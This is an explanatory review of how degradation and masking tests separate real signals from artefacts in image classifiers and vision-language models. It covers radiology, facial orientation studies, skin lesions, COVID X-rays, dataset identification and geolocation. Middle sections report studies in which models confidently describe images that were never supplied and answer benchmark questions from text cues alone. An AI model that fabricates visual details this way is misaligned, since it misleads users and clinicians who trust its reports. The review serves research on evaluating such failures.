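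A score of 0.80 is well above the 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 by 4 pixels, so the lower scores no longer need an unusual explanation. The 4 by 4 networks could plausibly have used differences in grey values, build, age or view, or some combination of them, but it is still unclear which.

On intact images the AUC is 0.98, or d² = 8.4, about six times what the identified cues supply. Most of what separates the groups must therefore come from something else, probably the arrangement of the pixels and the fine detail that survives high-pass filtering. The single-equipment results are evidence against the scanner's identity as the main source, and the patient data are evidence against body mass index and the recorded diseases. No study described here has traced the rest of the difference to a particular body structure or step in taking and processing the image.

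## Blurred faces and images with the subject removed

Photographs of faces have caused a similar dispute. In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a classifier could predict sexual orientation from dating profile photographs. They passed about 35,000 photographs of white Americans through VGGFace, a network built to recognise individual people, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting features. From a single photograph, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. People who judged the same photographs reached 0.61 and 0.54.

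A classifier given only the outline of the face scored 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that hormone levels in the womb affect both sexual orientation and face shape. The result can support that theory only if the classifier used anatomy, and critics soon suggested other cues.

### Faces reduced to 25 squares

Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the experiment with 20,910 dating-site photographs, this time of people from many countries. He also averaged each cropped face down to 5 by 5 pixels, and then to a single pixel, and trained new simple linear classifiers on the results. These used only 75 numbers as input (three colour values for each of the 25 pixels), or three for the single pixel.

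| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Features from VGGFace | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Distances between points on the face | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| The face as 5 by 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| The face as one pixel | Barely above 0.5 | Barely above 0.5 |

Leuner reports these figures as AUCs but describes calculating them from the classifiers' yes-or-no answers. That would make them the share of correct answers in two groups of equal size. If the classifiers' underlying scores are roughly normally distributed, the true AUCs for the 5 by 5 images would be nearer 0.68 and 0.80.

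Twenty-five squares were therefore about as useful as detailed measurements of the face. A classifier can get most of the way to the VGGFace score on these photographs using images that show no nose or jawline, although the VGGFace classifier may still have used both.

Leuner slightly overstates what blurring removes by describing the blurred images as containing colour information and nothing about the shape or size of facial features. The squares keep their positions, so a dark patch at the bottom can still indicate a beard, and the corners can show the wall or sky behind the person. Average colour alone was almost useless to a linear classifier in the one-pixel test, which suggests that this coarse layout matters.

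In Leuner's data, straight women and gay men had noticeably brighter faces. He suggests several reasons, including a biological difference in facial brightness, make-up, professional lighting, editing, and the way different phones and websites compress pictures. The blur test can't distinguish most of these, because paler skin, foundation and a brighter lamp all raise the same numbers, just as tissue and exposure did in the example of two classes one grey level apart. Compression is less likely, since averaging removes most of its traces, though a website that also changes colour or contrast would still affect the blurred image.

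The scores could also reflect differences between the dating sites that Leuner's photographs came from. All the straight people's photographs came from one site. About 90 per cent of the gay men's photographs that he downloaded came from a second site, which caters only to gay men, and about 93 per cent of the gay women's came from a third. If the final selection kept those proportions, a classifier that only recognised the site would have an AUC of about 0.95. Differences between the sites in cropping, picture processing, or the age and nationality of their users could therefore account for every score in the table.

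Testing the classifiers only on people from the first site would remove this problem. If the same proportions hold, the final selection should contain several hundred photographs of gay men and women from that site, enough to distinguish an AUC of 0.63 from guessing.

### Grooming, camera angle and Kosinski's reply

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argue that Wang and Kosinski's classifier could have used visible habits instead of anatomy. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Straight women reported wearing make-up more often than gay women did. Gay men and women were more likely than straight men and women to wear glasses, and straight men were more likely than gay men to have beards and work outdoors. For women, answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted sexual orientation with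 an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as the classifier achieved from a photograph.

They also explain the outline result by camera angle. A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so two groups who hold their phones differently will seem to have differently shaped faces. The survey shows that habits contain enough information to explain the score for women, but it can't show that the classifier used them.

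Kosinski replied that the classifier did about equally well on Facebook profile pictures. This makes it less likely that the classifier's accuracy came from a quirk of dating sites, but people wear the same beards and glasses on Facebook and may hold their phones the same way.

He also argued that the photographs weren't unusually revealing, because human judges did no better on them than earlier judges had done on standardised laboratory portraits. But people can miss a cue, or see it and not know how much weight to give it. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a course on quantitative reasoning, makes this objection to the whole comparison between people and the classifier. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas the judges had none to learn from.

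Kosinski also argued that VGGFace was trained to recognise people and so concentrates on features that don't change between photographs. Such training may weaken other information without removing it. Ramos and colleagues recovered camera traces from many encoders not trained to detect cameras. Wang and Kosinski themselves list grooming style among the features their classifier used.

Leuner tested some of these cues directly. When he selected photographs so that equal shares of gay and straight men had facial hair, the VGGFace classifier still scored 0.67, and it did equally well when he balanced glasses. Neither cue alone explains the result for men. He also tested pairs of photographs of three people, with changes in glasses, facial hair or make-up and in camera angle. Each classifier gave both photographs of a person the same label. Three people is a very small sample, and Leuner notes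 that the similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes within each pair may have helped the blurred-image classifier.

### Hiding the skin lesion

Blurring leaves a coarse version of the whole picture, so a model could still use the face, the background, or both. A complementary test removes the subject and keeps the surroundings sharp. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) gives an example using portraits from the Yale Faces B collection. A network given only the top left 20 by 20 pixels of each portrait, which contained no part of the face, still classified the portraits far better than chance.

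Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, applied the test to skin cancer. They used 2,594 close-up images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection, and trained networks to tell melanomas from benign lesions. They removed the medically useful content in stages and trained new networks at each stage. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline. Then they covered the outline with a black box. Finally they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, or about 70 per cent of the 299 by 299 image.

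In a follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) list the AUCs and add a control. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so the surroundings were the same in every picture.

| What happened to the lesion | Original surroundings | Identical surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Left visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
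| Blacked out, with its outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Covered by a box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Covered by a box of about 70% of the picture or more | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With the largest box and the original surroundings, the network saw no part of the lesion and still scored 0.711. On 100 images from the same archive, with the lesions in full view, 157 German dermatologists had scored 0.67. A network's score can therefore look impressive even when it hasn't seen the disease. The two scores come from different sets of images, so they don't show that the network would beat dermatologists.

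Part of the 0.711 score comes from the box. In the bottom right cell of the table, the pictures differ only in the size and position of the box, and the network scores 0.598. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions, and the largest ones need a larger box, so the mask reveals a real medical cue. The difference between 0.598 and 0.711 must come from the skin and anything else around the lesion.

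The cue also carried over to other images. Networks trained on the ISIC images with the largest box scored 0.715 on 872 images from a teaching atlas. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that the two collections may share the same bias, but a real property of the surrounding skin would carry over too.

To find the cause, Bissoto and colleagues marked seven likely artefacts by hand in every image, including rulers, ink, gel bubbles, hair and dark corners. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy. The networks might combine several weak cues, but they think the main cause is more probably something people can't see, such as a slight difference in equipment or procedure. The test therefore showed that the cue was outside the lesion but didn't identify it.

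### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Most took their COVID images from a single public repository and their other images from older collections. One team combined 50 COVID images from the repository with 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays and reported 98 per cent accuracy. A network could have achieved that by recognising which collection an image came from, or by telling adults from children.

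Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, measured how easily a network can recognise which collection an X-ray came from. They resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained a network to tell four collections apart: the COVID repository, the children's X-rays and two large American collections.

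| Pair of collections | AUC with a 300-pixel square | AUC with a 240-pixel square, cropping and evened-out contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVID repository and NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| COVID repository and CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| COVID repository and children's X-rays | 0.993 | 0.974 |
| NIH and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.990 |

Anatomy may explain the result for the children's X-rays, since a child's shoulders and ribs differ from an adult's. It is much less likely to explain the result for NIH and CheXpert, where the network's ranking was almost perfect. Maguolo and Nanni noticed that the CheXpert images have stronger contrast, but evening out the contrast hardly lowered the score.

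They also trained networks to separate COVID images from all others, each time leaving one of the three older collections out of training and using it for the test. The AUC was 0.68 with NIH left out, 0.62 with CheXpert and at most 0.42 with the children's X-rays. The networks labelled nearly every test image as COVID. They had apparently learned what the older collections in the training data looked like and treated anything unfamiliar as COVID.

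*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a systematic review of COVID models for chest X-rays and CT scans, found 2,212 studies and judged 61 good enough to include. It concluded that none of their models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or underlying biases.

### What success without the subject is evidence of

A large signal can survive blurring, so a high score on blurred images is only weak evidence of an artefact. A high score after the subject is removed is stronger evidence, because few signals survive removal. Suppose an artefact would survive either operation 80 per cent of the time, half of all signals survive strong blurring, and one signal in ten can be found outside the subject. Success after blurring is then 1.6 times as likely with an artefact as with a signal (0.8/0.5), while success after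 removal is 8 times as likely (0.8/0.1). These numbers are invented, but removal will give the larger ratio wherever a disease is mostly confined to the removed part.

Some diseases aren't confined in this way. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and also cause fluid to collect in the lungs, so a network that detects it with the heart covered may be using a valid signal. Melanoma is more common in people with sun-damaged skin, and that damage can be visible around the lesion. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues thought the edges of their images were unlikely to contain anything medically useful, but a year later they accepted that the skin around a lesion might provide legitimate context.

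The skin around a lesion can also reveal the patient's age. Melanoma becomes more common with age, so wrinkled skin predicts it, although wrinkles are neither part of the tumour nor a product of the camera. Doctors also consider age. A model that estimates a patient's overall risk should do the same, but if a model is meant to judge the lesion itself, any accuracy it gains from age shouldn't count in its evaluation.

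Because these experiments retrained the networks, they don't show directly whether a network trained on whole images uses the surroundings. The table of skin results gives some evidence that it does, since making the surroundings identical lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.815 even with the lesion visible. The networks therefore got information from the surroundings that they didn't get from the lesion.

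### Naming the dataset

Maguolo and Nanni's experiment is a medical version of "Name That Dataset", a test Torralba and Efros introduced in 2011, in which a classifier identifies the collection each picture came from. *Name that manufacturer* (2020), a paper on head scans, reports that Torralba and Efros's classifier chose correctly among 12 collections 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for guessing. Another team later ran the same test on four collections of brain scans and reached 66 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing.

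Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger and more varied collections. They trained a network on a million pictures each from YFCC, CC and DataComp, the three internet collections that Zeng and colleagues later studied. The network identified the right collection for 84.7 per cent of new pictures. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent. Even a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4 per cent.

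Liu and He suspected that the networks might be using compression or colour-storage traces. To test this, they degraded all the pictures and trained new networks on them:

| Degradation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7 |
| Strong random colour changes | 80.2 |
| Strong added noise | 75.1 |
| Strong blur | 78.1 |
| Reduction to 64 by 64 pixels | 78.4 |
| Reduction to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4 |

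They concluded that the networks use more than low-level traces. As further evidence, they took a network trained only to name the collection each image came from and used its features to recognise objects in ImageNet. This gave 27.7 per cent accuracy, against 6.7 per cent for a network with random weights. The network had therefore learned something about what pictures show, though far less than networks trained for general use, which reached 68 per cent or more.

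Zeng and colleagues found stronger evidence that the collections differ in content. They had a vision-language model describe each picture in words, then trained a language model to name the collection from the description alone. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time with one-sentence descriptions and 66.1 per cent with longer ones. A description contains no pixels, so compression and camera traces can hardly explain this accuracy. For example, YFCC has more outdoor scenes, and DataComp has more digital graphics.

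### Traces of a picture's original size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that such studies greatly overstate differences in content because they don't account for the original image sizes. The collections differ in typical image size, and the training program resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels. An image 100 pixels wide becomes soft when enlarged, while one 640 pixels wide stays crisp when shrunk. Colour changes and moderate noise or blur don't necessarily remove this difference in sharpness.

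To test this, they generated meaningless textures at two sizes and gave them to three networks trained on real pictures. The networks assigned 75 to 83 per cent of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp, where small pictures are common, but only 23 to 26 per cent of the 640-pixel ones. They assigned about half of the 640-pixel textures to CC, which has many pictures of that size. The textures showed no objects at either size, so this difference is good evidence that these networks respond to traces of the original size.

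Two further experiments are harder to interpret. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to about 70. That step weakens resizing traces, but it also removes real detail. They also trained networks on only the detail that shrinking and re-enlarging removes from a picture, and accuracy rose to between 88 and 89 per cent. This lost detail includes the edges of objects and the grain of the camera, though they treat it as purely a product of resizing.

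Resizing traces are also a poor explanation for Liu and He's result at 32 by 32 pixels. If the program averaged pixels when it shrank the images, most differences in fine sharpness would be lost. Coarser cues would remain, such as the white backgrounds that some researchers in Liu and He's study noticed in DataComp.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in content without training on the collections' names. They took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and sorted the pictures into three groups by the similarity of those features. The groups matched the collections for only 47 per cent of the pictures, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The same method recovered the ten object categories of CIFAR-10 with 82 per cent accuracy. They conclude that most of the apparent difference in content disappears when it is measured with this method.

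One of their checks shows why this conclusion is too strong. They sharpened and enlarged the DataComp pictures with a neural network, then tried to tell the new versions from the originals. A linear classifier trained on DINOv2 features was right 76.6 per cent of the time, but the grouping method scored 50.0 per cent, the same as guessing. They count this as a strength because the difference has nothing to do with content. But the method failed to detect a difference that was present in the features, so it could also fail to detect a difference in content. It probably did, since the language model could name the collection from a written description 66.1 per cent of the time.

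## Vision-language models that answer with little or no image

An X-ray classifier receives only pixels, so if it beats chance on sound test data, the pixels must contain information about the label. A vision-language model also receives a question, which can be enough to work out the answer. A model asked what colour a banana is can answer "yellow" however blurred the picture is, because the answer comes from the question's wording or general knowledge. The image need not contain any signal or artefact for the model to succeed.

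The image's contribution is the information it adds about the answer once the question is known. This is written I(A;V|Q), where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. Suppose 90 per cent of questions with a certain wording have the answer "yes" and the rest "no". The wording leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so even a perfectly sharp image can add at most that much, and blurring the image can remove no more than it added.

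Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that the best possible model that ignores the image has an average training error only I(A;V|Q) higher than the best model that uses it. This quantity is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. It is small when the question's wording nearly determines the answer, so ordinary training then gives a model little reward for using the image.

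The simplest way to check whether a model needs the image is to remove it. Any accuracy above guessing must then come from the text.

### Six benchmarks without their images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, found that leading models often answered medical test questions correctly without the accompanying images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard benchmarks. VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM covers expert medical questions. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME are more general.

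The team left out the images but kept the prompts, including the instruction to answer from the image, and didn't mention that anything was missing. They then calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1 answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (43.8 per cent) correctly without images and 61.5 per cent with them. Its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, is 71 per cent. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without images. This share ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

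Asadi and colleagues report that in every pair of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images brought. This is the same as saying that every mirage score was above 50 per cent. However, counts elsewhere in their paper give lower scores for Gemini-3-Pro on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8 / 61.5 = 71% | 44.9 / 63.5 = 71% | 32.1 / 68.8 = 47% |
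| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9 / 65.5 = 67% | 49.2 / 65.9 = 75% | 37.9 / 77.8 = 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9 / 76.0 = 63% | 49.6 / 68.0 = 73% | 44.6 / 81.0 = 55% |

The counts may come from a separate run. Either way, images helped the newer Gemini model much more than the older one.

The mirage score also doesn't correct for guessing. The VQA-RAD questions in this test all have yes-or-no answers, so a model that answered every question correctly with the images and guessed without them would still have a mirage score of about 50 per cent. If every MicroVQA question has five options, guessing earns 20 per cent, and GPT-5.1 beat that by 23.8 points without images and 41.5 points with them. The ratio is then 57 per cent, compared with 71 per cent before subtracting chance.

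The remaining accuracy comes partly from legitimate medical knowledge, since a patient's age and symptoms narrow down a diagnosis even without a scan, and partly from the benchmarks. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to those question sets.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, ReXVQA, it beat the leading vision-language models, as well as radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. This is equivalent to retraining a model with the images fully degraded, so it shows that the questions contain cues to the answers, but not whether other models use them.

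Experimenters often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This method probably misses some, because GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks with that instruction than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present. But the instruction also asked for a written reason, which alone might have changed the answers.

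### What the mirage score leaves open

A model's score without images doesn't show what the model does when it has an image, even on questions it could have guessed. GPT-5.1's two MicroVQA results imply that images turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 17.7 per cent of the questions. The figure could be as high as 56.2 per cent if images also turned many right answers into wrong ones. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images.

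They also discarded every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options.

GPT-5.1 may still be able to read microscope images despite this result. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent of questions, so the procedure discards many questions by luck. It also keeps questions whose most plausible answer is wrong, and these are likely to be harder with the image too. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new accuracies as absolute measures.

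A model's fluent description of a heavily blurred scan is poor evidence that it detected anything in the scan. The team asked 200 questions about images that did not exist, and on average every model they tested described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number. When asked which tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

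### Looking inside the models

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for traces of this behaviour in the models' internal values, or activations. They asked the open models Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected that the image was missing. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations recorded with the image present.

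A probe might succeed just by recognising the topic of a question. To prevent this, the team paired responses that had opposite labels but answered paraphrases of the same question about the same image. Linear probes trained on the models' main activations for these pairs were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 45 to 67 per cent for a classifier that used only the words of the response and 50 per cent for guessing.

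Accuracy rose to between 71 and 97 per cent when the probes received the change in activations caused by adding the image. This increase is less impressive because the labels already depend on how much the response changes when the image is added, and similar responses probably go with similar activations.

The labels are also uncertain. A model may read an image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed without the image, and the method labels that response mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

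Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that models produce these answers either directly from the text or by forming false visual content internally. Their main evidence is that probes generally distinguished the two kinds of response better on VQA-RAD than on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. They suggest that false visual content dominates on VQA-RAD because its wording gives little help, while a mixture of the two makes the other benchmarks harder for a single probe. On average, VQA-RAD's question text lowered the log-probability that Ovis gave to the right answer by 0.41, while MMMU-Pro's raised it by 1.20. The benchmarks also differ in format, since MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice and VQA-RAD is not, which could also affect the probes.

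### Blank images and wrong images

Experimenters can also replace the image instead of removing it. Ahmed and colleagues separately tested three kinds of replacement: blank images, images from another domain (such as a document in place of an X-ray), and different images from the same domain. They trained models to answer when given the correct image and to decline when given a replacement. Another model judged whether each response treated the image as if it supported the question.

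Over 15 training runs on ten models, the overall failure rate fell from between 45 and 88 per cent to between 3 and 18 per cent. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four runs were:

| Image supplied | Kind of failure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answers as if the image were valid | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| From another domain | Answers as if the image were valid | 23.7 | 3.5 |
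| Wrong image from the same domain | Answers as if the image were valid | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Correct | Declines to answer | 2.6 | 14.8 |

After training, a wrong image from the same domain was the hardest case for every model. A program can recognise a blank image without reading the question, because every pixel is black. But another patient's chest X-ray shows the same kind of anatomy and may come from the same scanner, so a model can detect the mistake only by comparing the image with the question. Training on only correct and blank images removed the failures on blank images but left a failure rate of 91.6 per cent on both kinds of wrong image.

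Showing the model the wrong image is a stricter control than showing it a blank one. A model might answer "pneumonia" whenever a question mentions fever and the image is any chest X-ray, but decline to answer when the image is blank. Its score would collapse with blank images, wrongly suggesting that it had been reading each patient's scan. The score would stay the same with other patients' X-rays, showing that the model only needed a chest X-ray to be present.

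However, a wrong image may happen to show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues found only two likely cases of this among 3,000 training pairs, but responses to wrong images are hard to judge. Two labellers disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images from the same domain, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

The prompt can also inflate the failure rate. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses unrelated images in one condition and blank or noise images in another. A second model checks each response for signs of doubt, but the basic prompt asks for only the letter of the chosen option, which can't express any. When Ahmed and colleagues told the untrained Qwen model to answer directly, its failure rate rose from 44.7 to 89.9 per cent.

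Training a model to decline questions also complicates degradation tests. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images, the share of questions that one trained version of Qwen declined rose from 22.2 to 74.8 per cent. An experimenter who counts every refusal as a wrong answer could wrongly conclude that the model cannot use what remains in the image.

### Guessing an object from the scene

Even when a model needs the image, it may not need the part the question is about. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an image contains a named object. Without the image, the models scored near chance, so the wording alone was almost no help. But most still scored well above chance when the researchers blacked out much of the image or mixed it with noise.

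The team then took pictures where the correct answer had been "yes" and blacked out only the object's own pixels. The models had said "yes" to 93 to 99 per cent of the originals, and they still said "yes" to 67 to 94 per cent of the edited pictures, perhaps partly because the black patch kept the object's outline. When the team covered a whole box around the object, the range fell to 44 to 84 per cent.

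Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. Six models still reported the original object in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. Imperfect editing may explain some of these answers, but the rest of the scene can also suggest the object. A baseball field, for example, makes a glove likely even if no glove is visible. A model that relies on the field is using a real cue in the image, but it hasn't detected the glove.

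### Locating nearly featureless photographs

Photo geolocation, or working out where a picture was taken, is an informal example of the same difficulty. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* described tests of OpenAI's model o3 on photographs with hardly any landmarks. The author re-saved screenshots of the pictures to remove metadata, which can include GPS coordinates, and mirrored the pictures to make them harder to match with others online.

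| Photograph | o3's first answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plain near the Texas–New Mexico border | Llano Estacado | Right region; a more specific guess was about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep | Right area |
| Student room in California | Ohio State University, as a typical example | Wrong |
| Close-up of a lawn in Michigan | Pacific Northwest | Wrong |
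| Close-up of the Mekong, almost plain brown | The Ganges | Wrong; the Mekong was its fourth guess |

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* quotes a reader who found the Nepal answer less impressive than it looks, because the slopes of Everest are the first place anyone would guess for a flag among high, bare rocks. The author replied that o3 had reasoned about the trail through Gorak Shep, not just Everest. In two further tests, o3 correctly placed a vague picture from Mount Fuji but missed one from Mount Olympus in Greece.

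Another reader tested o3 on ten personal photographs. It located four exactly or to within about 3 kilometres: a valley in Jerusalem, a resort in Costa Rica, a fort in Maryland and a factory in Detroit. It missed the other six by between 230 and 10,500 kilometres. The reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations. Ten photographs are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the Fuji and Everest results.

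A model could do better at tourist sites because it has learned to recognise their details from many pictures, or because it guesses popular places. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose close-ups of rock look identical on two mountain trails, and 90 per cent of such pictures were taken on the famous one. A program that always names the famous trail is right about 90 per cent of the time on a random sample, although it can't tell the trails apart. Its accuracy falls to 50 per cent when the sample has equal numbers of pictures from both trails.

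False metadata can test whether a model reads a picture's location from the file. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that o3 narrowly beat the skilled player Sam Patterson over five rounds. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson as saying that o3 named all five countries correctly. According to Willison, Patterson then gave o3 pictures with false GPS coordinates, and it identified a mismatch between coordinates in suburban Bangkok and a picture of a coffee-growing area in the Andes. These results are evidence against simple copying from the metadata. They provide little evidence about featureless pictures, because about half of Patterson's pictures contained place-name signs, according to a count in Astral Codex Ten.

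### Current models on small and degraded images

Random text avoids the problem of base rates, because neither the question nor general knowledge helps a model guess it. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, printed random five-character codes in ten sizes on plain backgrounds and asked seven current models to read them. Each character was one of 22, so a guess is right about once in 5.2 million attempts.

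The readable size is the letter height at which a model gets half the codes exactly right. When the letters were less than half that height, no model read any code correctly. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the readable size was 4.2 pixels on an image 1,024 pixels wide but 12.0 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide. Much of the difference arises because the online service shrinks large images before the model receives them. An experimenter who uploads a large image may therefore be testing the model on a degraded one without knowing it.

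Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They sent each photograph whole, and then as an overview with up to nine enlarged tiles:

| Model | Whole photograph (%) | With tiles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's figure is low mainly because OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the photographs as too large. The model scored 79.0 per cent on the photographs that the setting accepted. Tiles helped Claude and Gemini partly by restoring lost detail, but they also helped Claude on photographs that its service had not shrunk.

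The models also differed in how often they gave confident wrong answers when a detail was lost. On questions they answered correctly only with tiles, the two Gemini models did so 43 to 48 per cent of the time when shown the whole photograph, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for the two Claude models. When random codes were too small to read, Gemini rarely claimed to have read them. Vohra and Xu suggest that multiple-choice questions encourage guessing because they always offer a plausible option.

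*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 somewhat older models on scans and other medical images with added noise, blur, motion and similar faults. Average accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, to 36.6 per cent, and GPT-5's fell by 3.5 points, to 64.5 per cent. The models' answers stayed about as consistent across repeated attempts, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

The small drop could mean that the models still read the damaged images well, or that many of their answers never depended on the images. Radiologists removed questions whose wording obviously gave away the answer, but people can easily miss subtler hints. One of the benchmark's three sources is MedXpertQA, on which Asadi and colleagues' models scored 38 to 49 per cent without images. Running the same questions without images, and with other patients' images, would show how much of the remaining accuracy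 comes from the scans.

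## How to design a test that separates signal from artefact

A planned series of experiments can come close to separating signal from artefact, though no single degradation test can do it. Suppose a network detects an invented lung-scarring disease on full-size chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.90. A new network of the same type, trained and tested on X-rays shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, still reaches 0.70. Radiologists recognise the disease by fine lines about 4 millimetres apart, which form patches about 40 millimetres wide. The X-rays come from four hospitals, where staff often use a portable machine for the sickest patients.

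### Claims and the results that would count against them

These scores could tempt someone to make three different claims:

| Claim | Kind of claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 by 8 images contain information about the disease label | Presence | Networks trained on shuffled labels also score about 0.70, so the score comes from a fault in the experiment |
| The full-size network needs the fine lines | Use | Its AUC stays at 0.90 after a blur removes the lines |
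| The coarse cue comes from the disease | Validity | The 8 by 8 score falls to chance among patients X-rayed with the same machine and settings |

The experimenter should write such a list before seeing any scores, because almost any curve is easy to explain afterwards. A score at chance level on 8 by 8 images would not refute the first claim, since a network can fail to extract information that the image contains.

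### Choosing the degradation strengths

The size of the sign on the X-ray determines which strengths of degradation are worth testing. Suppose each X-ray shows an area 400 millimetres wide in 1,024 pixels, and the experimenter averages these into larger pixels after applying a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of half the width of a larger pixel.

| Pixels across | Width of a pixel (mm) | Contrast left in the fine lines | Width of a patch in pixels |
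|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.4 | 100% | 102 |
| 256 | 1.6 | 36% | 26 |
| 128 | 3.1 | 1% | 13 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 0% | 3 |
| 8 | 50 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 400 | 0% | 0.1 |

With averaging alone, evenly spaced lines would appear at 128 pixels as false stripes about 14 millimetres apart, with 26 per cent of the lines' original contrast. The blur removes nearly all of this contrast.

If the full-size network needs the lines, its score should drop mainly as the resolution falls from 1,024 to 128 pixels. A drop between 32 and 8 pixels would suggest that it relies on the patches. If networks retrained on images reduced to a single pixel still beat chance, overall brightness predicts the label.

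At each size, the experimenter should test the full-size network on the shrunken X-rays, enlarged again to 1,024 pixels, and also retrain new networks from several random starts. Suppose the full-size network's score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 at 128 pixels, while the retrained networks score 0.82. The retrained networks lose only 0.08 without the lines, so most of the full-size network's loss of 0.30 comes from being unable to use what remains. It may have relied on the lines, or the smooth images may have been unfamiliar. As a control, the experimenter can remove an equally strong band of other frequencies. If the score falls as much, the original fall is weak evidence that the network relied on the lines.

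### Splitting by patient and hospital

All of a patient's images should be on the same side of the train-test split. Dack and Dai mention patient overlap between the two sides as a possible reason why COVID-19 models with reported accuracies above 99 per cent often proved unusable in clinics.

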